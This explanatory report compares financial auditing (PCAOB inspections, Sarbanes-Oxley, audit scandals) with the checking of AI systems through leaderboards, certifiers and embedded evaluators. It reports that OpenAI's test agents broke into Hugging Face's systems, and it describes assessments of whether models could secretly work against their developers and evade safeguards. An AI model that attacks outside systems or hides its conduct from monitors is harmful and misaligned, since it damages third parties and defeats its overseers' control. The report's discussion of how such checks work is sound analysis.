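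The Italian case comes closer than Gujarat to testing assignment alone, because Italy did not add second measurements or bonuses for accuracy. The results support the idea that choosing the auditor gives the client power. Effects were larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed, and where the new one lived at least an hour's travel away. But Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audit reports, and these auditors advise on budgets as well as checking them. Better advice from a more distant adviser could have produced some of the gains.

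The lottery may also involve a trade-off between choosing an unbiased auditor and choosing a well-informed one, since Vannutelli reports larger effects when the auditor had more expertise. In towns with more than 5,000 inhabitants, the law restricted the lottery to experienced auditors, and the gains there were still sizeable.

The mayors of large towns never accepted the change. In December 2019, during negotiations over the national budget, they won back the right to appoint the head of the committee that audits them.

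## Public inspection of auditors since 2002

Gujarat and Italy stopped the audited party from choosing its auditor. After Enron, the United States still let companies choose and pay their auditors but changed who supervised the auditors' work. Congress made this change in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it passed almost unanimously and President George W. Bush signed in July 2002.

### What the act changed

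The act moved the job of hiring the auditor from managers to the audit committee, a group of directors who may not work for the company or take consulting fees from it. The committee also sets the auditor's fee and settles disputes between the auditor and managers. Auditors must tell the committee which other accounting treatments they discussed with managers and which they preferred. Enron's audit committee never heard most of Andersen's doubts, which this rule would have legally required Andersen to report.

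Auditors may no longer keep an audit client's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets, run its internal audit, or act as its recruiter, lawyer or investment banker. They may still sell the client tax advice if its audit committee approves in advance. The partner who leads an audit and the second partner who reviews it must hand over to colleagues after five years. The audit firm can keep the client indefinitely, unlike in Germany. American regulators considered a limit for firms in 2011 but dropped the idea after the House of Representatives voted to forbid one.

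Changing the partner seems to do little for audit quality. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used confidential inspection data to follow American partners over time. It found no sign that audits got worse as a partner's term went on, and little sign that they improved under a new partner.

Managers have also kept some influence over the auditor. Beck and Mauldin (2014), in *Who's Really in Charge?*, studied audit fees during the recession after 2007, when companies were pressing auditors to charge less. Fees fell more at companies with a powerful finance chief and less at those with a powerful audit committee. PCAOB staff interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*, informal talks with managers still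 have a meaningful influence on how those chairs judge an auditor.

The act's most ambitious part was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes bad ones. Until then audit firms had reviewed each other, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. The SEC appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its budget. Most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers, which SEC (2026) put at $306.0 million for 2026. A company pays for the inspection of its auditor as well as for the audit, but it can't withhold the levy if it dislikes the inspectors.

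### How an inspection works

Every year the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. In 2025 its staff reviewed parts of 780 audits at 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). Inspectors pick the hardest areas of an audit, such as revenue or the value of stock, then read the audit team's working papers and interview its members. If they still think something is wrong after discussing it with the team, they write it up and the firm replies in writing. The firm later gets the full draft report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board.

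PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) covers 64 KPMG audits. Inspectors chose 48 because they thought the accounts were more likely than most to contain errors, 12 at random, and 4 for a team that studies current topics such as work sent to offshore centres. KPMG audits 639 companies registered with the SEC, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Aandeel big four op Amerikaanse controlemarkt stabiel* (2026), so the inspectors reviewed the audits of about one client in ten.

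They found serious deficiencies in 8 of the 64, or 13 per cent, and all 8 were among those selected as risky. Combined figures for three years show how much the selection matters.

| KPMG audits reviewed, 2023 to 2025 | Number | With serious deficiencies | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen for risk | 139 | 31 | 22% |
| Chosen at random or by topic | 47 | 5 | 11% |

The published rate therefore probably overstates how often an ordinary KPMG audit is deficient, but the random sample is too small to give a reliable rate. Even if one KPMG audit in five were deficient, inspectors who picked 12 at random would have a 7 per cent chance of finding no deficient audits.

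### What a deficiency means

Newspapers quote the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, named after a section of the inspection report. Such a deficiency means that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still be correct. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, by the audit industry's Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), emphasizes this distinction and notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a restatement.

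That low number is less reassuring than it looks. The inspectors usually cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong, because they see only the auditor's papers and what the company has published, and have no access to its managers or books. The engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements at the chimney, while PCAOB staff check whether the auditor documented adequate evidence. An inspector reading EY's Wirecard files could have noticed that a bank's confirmation was missing, but would probably have accepted a convincing forgery.

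Inspection findings seem to identify worse audits. Aobdia (2019), in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, obtained confidential inspection results and found that companies whose audits had deficiencies were more likely to restate their accounts.

The reports don't tell investors everything the inspectors know. The PCAOB refers to the companies whose audits it criticises by labels such as "Issuer A", so shareholders can't tell whether their company's audit was one of them. The law also keeps criticisms of a firm's overall quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix them, but readers of a new report don't know which criticisms it omits.

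### The yearly results

| Year of inspection | All inspected audits | Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

The overall rates up to 2023 come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025), the Big Four's rates from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities*, and the rates for the last two years from Jha. The PCAOB first estimated the 2024 rate at 39 per cent. The Big Four's rate fell slowly through the 2010s and then rose again, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*.

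Inspection results vary a good deal with firm size. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give 2025 deficiency rates of 34 per cent for BDO and 33 per cent for Grant Thornton, the next two firms by size after the Big Four. BDO's rate was 86 per cent in 2023.

Regulators have interpreted the rise in deficiency rates after 2020 differently. Erica Williams, who became the PCAOB's chair in 2022, called the findings serious and said that auditors had signed opinions without finishing the work (*Chair Williams Statement on Rise in Audit Deficiency Rates*). PCAOB staff partly blamed the pandemic, and credited the later improvement to more in-person work, better training and closer supervision (*Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities*, 2025). In a statement on the board's budget, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2023) suspected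 that inspectors had begun to publish complaints they would once have made informally, and objected to counting trivial faults together with grave ones. The rate depends on both how well auditors work and how strictly inspectors judge them, and it isn't possible to separate the two using the published numbers.

### Did inspection make audits better?

In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) used share prices to test whether inspection made investors trust company accounts more. When a company announces a surprisingly high profit, its shares should rise less if investors doubt the accounts. Inspection reached companies at different times, depending on who audited them and when their financial year ended, so the economists could compare companies already covered with others that were not. Once inspection had begun, prices reacted significantly more strongly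 to surprises, and trading around annual reports increased. The staggered dates make it unlikely that some other event explains the change. However, the study measures investors' trust in the accounts, and investors could have trusted inspected auditors more than the auditors deserved.

At larger companies the auditor must also judge the internal controls, the routines that should catch errors and fraud. DeFond and Lennox (2017) found in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* that when inspectors identified more deficiencies in a firm's audits of controls, the firm afterwards told more clients that their controls were inadequate. The extra warnings went to clients whose accounts contained errors at the time, so the auditors were not issuing them just to protect themselves. Fees also rose, which suggests that the auditors were doing more work. The comparison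 allowed for fixed differences between firms and for trends common to all of them.

Foreign auditors provide another test of inspection, because some governments, including China's, kept American inspectors out for years. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the US. Auditors that the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began.

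Some auditors left the market rather than face inspection. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox counted more than 600 small firms that stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left were worse on average than those that stayed, and their former clients got stricter auditors.

Other findings are less favourable to the PCAOB. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), Lennox and Pittman found that clients did not seem to treat inspection reports as a useful guide to audit quality, and argued that outsiders knew less about audit firms than they had under peer review. One reason is that the reports leave out the overall judgement of the firm. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2015) studied Deloitte after the PCAOB publicly censured it in 2007. Deloitte lost clients and won fewer new ones over the next three years, as the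 reputation argument predicts, but the usual measures of its audit quality did not change.

On balance the evidence favours inspection. Inspection raised the chance of exposure, and auditors responded. These studies cannot show whether it did more than assigning auditors by lottery would have, because no American company has had its auditor assigned that way.

### Four firms that are hard to punish

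The Big Four audit 51 per cent of the companies registered with the SEC and about 80 per cent of the stock market by value. A multinational may have only one or two real alternatives to its present auditor, because it probably buys services from the other firms that they could not provide if they became its auditor.

Regulators are nervous about destroying another large audit firm. In 2005 KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing in selling illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors could have charged the firm but instead accepted $456 million and a promise of good behaviour, partly because a criminal charge had destroyed Andersen and losing KPMG would have left only three large firms. An audit firm that believes it is too important to close has less to fear from having its failings made public.

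Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG partners obtained confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors were going to review, through former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired. They went back over the files of those audits before the inspectors arrived. Meanwhile, some KPMG auditors shared answers to internal training exams, and a few altered the computer system so that they could pass with less than a quarter of the answers right. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for this misconduct.

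EY paid $100 million in 2022 after dozens of its auditors had cheated on the ethics exam for accountants and the firm had misled the SEC about the cheating. In 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million because more than 500 of its staff had shared exam answers. These cases do not show that the audits were wrong, but the firms' business depends on people trusting them when they say they did the work.

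Small audit firms can fail more completely than large ones. In May 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a Colorado firm with several hundred clients, including Donald Trump's media company. Its staff had copied the previous year's audit papers, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The SEC found that more than 1,500 company filings included the firm's work, and that at least three quarters of the audits and reviews behind them broke the PCAOB's standards. The firm and its owner paid $14 million.

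BF Borgers was one of the eight smaller firms that the PCAOB inspected annually in 2023. Despite the inspections, it kept signing opinions until the SEC stopped it, and hundreds of companies then had to find a new auditor at short notice.

### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate removed the clause.

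Supporters of the merger say that two regulators are doing one job at the expense of listed companies. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, calls the levy in effect a tax on them. The PCAOB also has to keep its disciplinary cases secret until they are over, whereas the SEC can sue in open court. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, has complained that audit firms drag cases out so that the public learns of them years later (National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026)).

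Opponents doubt that the SEC could take on the work. It has cut its staff by 18 per cent and would have to hire or retrain hundreds of inspectors. The levy also protects inspection from yearly arguments over the federal budget. In 2022 the PCAOB won the right to inspect auditors in China, which a new regulator might have to negotiate again. The SEC also brought only two cases against auditors in 2025, compared with 37 by the PCAOB, according to Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026).

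The SEC then used the powers it already had. Williams resigned in July 2025, and in January 2026 the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. It named Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at EY, as the new chairman (SEC, 2026). The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million, and roughly halved the chair's pay. In August the PCAOB decided to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

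Regulators now punish auditors less often. The SEC and the PCAOB together imposed $17.9 million in penalties on auditors in 2025, 66 per cent less than the year before, and almost all of the PCAOB's share came before Williams left. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* attributes 76 per cent of all penalties in the PCAOB's history to her three-and-a-half-year tenure, so some decline was likely under any successor. The SEC has since set up its own group to pursue auditors, and in November 2026 the PCAOB announced five specialised enforcement units (PCAOB's *All Auditor Updates*), so enforcement may recover.

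### Why did the findings fall so far?

The 2025 inspection results came out under the new board. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts them in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The Big Four's earlier progress pointed to a deficiency rate of 14 to 17 per cent, but the actual rate was 8 per cent. EY's rate fell from 28 per cent to 5 per cent in a single year. Kramer puts the odds that the Big Four's fall was luck at 1 in 14,000.

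Kramer also noticed that the four reports, which had all carried the same date a year earlier, now had different ones. The board dated KPMG's and Deloitte's reports 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. The different dates would make sense if some firms had asked the board to remove findings and it had taken time to consider the requests. Kramer admits that he is speculating, since the law keeps such challenges secret. He would like to know whether Logothetis and the SEC's chief accountant, both formerly of EY, stayed out of decisions about that firm.

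EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the improvement. The rate also fell from 52 to 18 per cent at the smaller American firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, so the decline extended well beyond the politically powerful firms. That fits either a general improvement in audits or a general relaxation of inspections.

Inspection results abroad did not improve as the American ones did. The rate at foreign members of the global audit networks rose slightly, from 24 to 26 per cent. Regulators around the world found problems in 35 per cent of the audits they inspected at the big networks, up from 34 per cent, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Canada's rate barely moved, at 23 per cent (CPAB (2026)). If better technology had caused the American fall, one would expect some improvement at the same networks elsewhere.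 That improvement may come later, or the money may have gone mainly to the American firms, so the comparison makes Kramer's suspicion more plausible without confirming it.

When the PCAOB published its own analysis in October 2026, Logothetis said it was still working to identify the causes. By then his priority was a different kind of inspection, in which inspectors would use each firm's internal assessments to find risky audits. He said this might let them review more of those audits (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026)). According to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, the plan is also to spend less effort on individual files and more on each firm's system of quality control.

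The rule behind this originally required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate that system. In June the PCAOB proposed dropping the requirement (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*), and the SEC approved a revised rule in November. Audit firms know their own weaknesses better than outsiders can, but a firm has a reason to make its internal reviews more favorable if it knows inspectors will use them to choose what to inspect.

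## Companies paid to check AI systems and their outputs

Buyers of AI have begun to rely on certifiers much as bond investors rely on rating agencies, but no public body inspects these certifiers' work as the PCAOB inspects the work of audit firms. "Audited" may mean that a certifier checked one of an AI system's answers, measured how often the system is wrong, or examined how its developer manages risks.

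| What the certifier checks | Who sells the check | Who usually pays | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One output, such as a translation | Translators, lawyers, other experts | The person who will use the output | Usually nothing |
| A system's error rate | Testing firms and bias auditors | The company that sells or uses the system | A score or a short summary |
| A developer's safety practices | Mostly non-profit evaluators | Developers and donors | A report, often after the developer has removed confidential parts |

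### Checking a single answer

A hospital that uses an AI system to translate a consent form can pay a translator to correct the result against the original. Translation agencies sell this as post-editing. Law firms do something similar when a lawyer checks the citations in a brief that software drafted. The hospital chooses the translator and may be sued if the form is wrong, so it has good reason to choose a strict translator. Its patients also rely on the form without seeing the check, but their interests mostly match the hospital's.

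The main problem with checking AI outputs is cost. A translator checking a translation may have to read every line of both texts to find the one sentence that reverses the original's meaning, which can take nearly as long as translating the text herself. A company whose system gives a million answers a day can't pay people to read them all, so it has to check a sample or have another AI system do the checking.

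### What a clean sample proves

To certify an error rate, an auditor draws outputs at random and has experts mark each one right or wrong. If the system's error rate is r, the chance that n outputs contain no errors is (1 − r)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 outputs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. An auditor who finds none in 300 can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent, because a worse system would produce such a sample less than one time in twenty. For any sample with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

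| Outputs sampled | Errors found | The error rate is probably below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

An AI system that answers a million questions a day with an error rate of 1 per cent gives 10,000 wrong answers a day. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million answers, an auditor would need to check about three million answers and find no failures. Sampling is therefore a poor way to rule out rare disasters.

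The calculation also assumes that the auditor draws the sample. Suppose 5 per cent of a system's outputs are wrong. A random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about once in five million attempts. But a client that picks the outputs itself needs to read only about 316, on average, to collect 300 correct ones, and the certificate would look the same as one based on a random sample. Even an honest client could bias the sample, for example by sending outputs from before a change to the system or leaving out a batch that staff had already corrected.

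The auditor must also notice the errors. If her experts spot only half of them, finding none in a sample of 300 shows that the error rate is probably below 2 per cent, rather than below 1 per cent. For many outputs, such as summaries or medical advice, experts will disagree about what counts as an error, so an auditor can please the client by judging leniently, just as she could with the value of a sports club's memberships.

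Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use software to score job candidates to have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats men and women and people of different races, and to post a summary. The employer or the software's vendor hires the auditor and normally supplies the records. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), students looked for summaries from 391 employers and found 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the missing summaries don't prove that anyone broke it. But an employer with an embarrassing result can easily keep it private by deciding that the law doesn't apply.

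### Publishing the best of many tests

Developers can also get a public score from a leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard for chatbots, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players, and developers advertise high rankings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the Llama 4 release.

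Some of the winning version's score will be luck. If all 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors above their true level. For the bond issuer in the earlier example, who asked three agencies, the gap was 0.85 standard errors. To gauge the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received scores 17 points apart.

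The same trick would work on the 300-output certificate. A system with a true error rate of 1 per cent has a 4.9 per cent chance of producing a sample with no errors. If its developer may commission 27 samples and publish one, the chance that at least one has no errors is 74 per cent. The reader can't correct for this without knowing how many samples the developer discarded.

Testing many versions differs from rating shopping in that releasing the best of 27 versions may give the public a better product, while publishing the best grade does not change the bond. The leaderboard's operators made a similar argument in defense of private testing and said that new votes after release correct early scores inflated by luck. Several researchers behind the study also worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

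This defence holds only if the developer releases the version it tested. Meta advertised Llama 4 with a leaderboard score from an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the publicly released version later ranked far lower.

The study also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with published weights together received less than a third. In one experiment, training on leaderboard data more than doubled a model's win rate on similar questions. KPMG's partners gained a similar advantage when they learned which audits the PCAOB's inspectors would review. Singh and colleagues recommended that the operators limit private testing and stop developers from withdrawing scores. Economists had proposed a similar remedy for credit ratings, requiring agencies to publish every grade.

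### Auditors that run the client's model

Human experts are slow and expensive, so auditors increasingly use AI models to read outputs and records. If the auditor's model resembles the one it is checking, the two may miss the same faults. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) used a method from engineering to work out how much this matters.

Suppose the client's system misses a fault with probability a, and the auditor's model misses it with probability b. If the misses are independent, both happen with probability a × b. If they are correlated,

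**P(both miss) = a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))**

where ρ is the correlation between the misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). If each model misses 10 per cent of faults, the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.44 then gives 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5 per cent.

| Correlation | Both miss the fault | Share of the system's misses that the auditor catches | Independent opinions that nine such auditors provide |
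| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% | 3.5 |
| 0.44 | 5.0% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 1 |

The last column uses the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of auditors and ρ is the correlation. Adding auditors never gives the client more than the equivalent of 1/ρ independent opinions, or about 2.3 when ρ is 0.44. Rating agencies got the same calculation wrong for mortgages.

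Ghanem and Al-Bander derived the 0.44 figure from a published test in which nine AI judges, drawn from seven families of models, were together worth roughly two independent votes. Models bought from different companies may therefore still be substantially correlated. The two researchers acknowledge that the figure may not carry over to auditing, because the judges in the test were grading text.

Shared blind spots also weaken an error-rate certificate. If an auditor's model catches only 9 per cent of the system's errors and finds none in 300 outputs, she has shown only that the system's error rate is probably below 11 per cent.

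The same paper proposes grading every audit from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, how many components its tools share with the client's system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator would get a 0 if it ran the client's model on the client's account of events. The rule would have given EY's 2018 audit of Wirecard a low grade because the trustee's letters were weak evidence, however well EY did on the rest.

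The researchers calculate that, for most kinds of fault, an outside firm using models from the same family as the client's finds and reports about 9 per cent of the faults the client missed. An in-house team with different tools and tamper-proof records finds and reports more than half. That result follows almost directly from the researchers' assumptions, including that 90 per cent of misses by models from the same family have common causes. They chose these numbers rather than measuring them.

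A similar problem has already come up in an investigation of OpenAI. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from another non-profit investigate. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

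The investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They acknowledged that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents because there were so many records, and that they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. A different model might have missed different things, but using one would also have required someone to pay for it and OpenAI's permission to see the records.

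### A design for auditing developers

An error rate describes one system at one time. It doesn't show whether the developer guards its models against theft, or what it does when a test goes wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for certifying the whole company. Auditors would verify the company's safety claims and judge its systems and practices against outside standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

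The paper argues for looking beyond products on sale because a model can do harm before its developer releases it. Six months later, agents in an internal test attacked Hugging Face.

Audits would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor had taken on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Largely the company's information, mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice, recommended for all developers of the most capable AI |
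| 2 | More non-public information, fewer of the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A clean opinion on a company's accounts has no scale showing how strong the evidence behind it is. EY's opinion on Wirecard looked like any other, though EY had relied on a trustee's word that the cash existed. A published level would have warned readers about that, provided EY graded its own work honestly.

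Depending on the level, auditors would examine the inner workings of models, the training process, the company's use of computing power and records of its decisions, and they would interview staff. Some secrets could stay on the company's premises, where a few auditors would read them under strict confidentiality agreements. The company could correct factual errors in the report, as a bond issuer can, but the auditors would choose their own measures. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the whole report, and the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

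Company accounts cover a past year, but a developer may change its AI model soon after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to expire automatically when those conditions change. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a new review.

The paper's proposed independence rules borrow heavily from accounting. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers, and people would have to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor or the reverse. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor. A non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The paper also calls it urgent to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check.

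The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three groups that assess AI systems and would benefit from more demand for that work. Some of the proposals would make their work harder, though, which makes the paper more credible. According to the paper, most outside assessments currently rely on public information. When a developer does grant deeper access, it can heavily influence the timing and scope of the work and what the assessor publishes.

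### Who chooses and pays under the 2026 measures

Governments and companies adopted several schemes for outside checks in the second half of 2026. Most leave the choice of auditor with the developer.

| Measure | Must a developer have an audit? | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 813 | No | The developer | The developer may pay, but never by result |
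| California's AB 1405 | No | The company that wants the audit | No set payer; auditors may not have interests likely to impair their objectivity |
| California's order N-9-26 | No | No change | No change |
| White House accord | No, it is voluntary | The developer | Left open |
| Developers' pledges to embed evaluators | No, it is voluntary | The developer | Left open when they made the pledges |

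California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, California is the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Hiring an IVO is voluntary. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The IVO must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control, and the state can suspend it for conflicts of interest.

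The ban on payment by result would probably have outlawed the old arrangement for rating mortgage securities, in which an agency was paid only if the bank chose its rating. It does not remove the hope of repeat business, which was the bigger worry for the agencies' managers. An IVO that upsets a developer can collect its full fee this year and lose the contract next year. In laboratory experiments, advisers on flat fees still leaned towards their side, which suggests that a fixed price won't remove sincere bias either.

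SB 813 gives developers a legal reason to want an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to the Mondaq note, courts may treat it as a mitigating factor. Rules that rewarded good credit ratings helped create demand for ratings that investors did not trust. If audit standards are weak, a certificate with value in court could similarly create demand for audits that people do not trust. But courts can discount a poor audit, while under the old capital rules for banks and brokers, ratings counted at face value.

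AB 1405 covers auditors whose work companies need in order to comply with state AI law. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may sell such an audit without registering with the state. Registered auditors may not check their own earlier work, as Andersen did with the Raptors. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the client in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting papers for at least ten years, which would help an investigator like the one who reviewed EY's files. They can lose their registration for a violation. AB 1405 does not seem to cover voluntary tests of a model.

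On 18 September Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought the deadlines forward. The state must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of the end of that year. The Mondaq note gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the registry. In the order, Newsom also asked four experts and the state agency to consider tougher measures, including IVOs that work inside developers' offices.

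Their report, published in November, proposes that the state set minimum safety standards and require large developers to undergo independent checks throughout a model's development and use (Newsom's announcement, in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). The IVOs would need a licence and would give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The report also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors itself, instead of letting developers hire them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). None of this is binding until the legislature acts, and members can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026.

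In late September, President Trump presented a voluntary accord with leading AI companies that encourages each company to find an independent external auditor or evaluator. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report, notes that it was still unsettled how outside evaluators would be funded, how much they would see and whom they would report to. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. One of its supporters, Representative Ted Lieu, called for a committee vote in September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

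The case against compulsory audits is that companies may do only the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the broadcaster that assessors find it harder to get companies to cooperate on deeper changes when the law requires the assessment. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, worries more about voluntary audits that companies stage to reassure the public. Auditors of company accounts generally became stricter once they had to undergo inspection, which supports her side to some extent. But a firm can still comply only on paper for years, as BF Borgers did.

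### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Developers themselves made the most generous promises of access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits on its work |
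| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to and can withhold information |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |
| METR | Alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring, in OpenAI's largest current training run of its kind | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
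| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

Most of the details come from Mother Jones, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mother Jones is not a neutral observer, because its parent company has sued OpenAI.

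Goodfire's assignment looks more like consulting than auditing. If a firm that helps fix a model during training later certified that model, it would be judging its own work, which AB 1405 forbids for the audits it covers. The other three resemble auditors, but OpenAI decided what each would examine and on what terms. A company can defend different terms for different jobs, but assessors can't easily check each other when no two of them see the same things.

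Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the staff's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. A worried employee is unlikely to speak freely on those terms. At Andersen, Carl Bass was removed after the client learned that he had objected, whereas here the danger is that the client would learn which of its own employees had talked.

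Employees had recent reasons to be cautious. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak had been the technical contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

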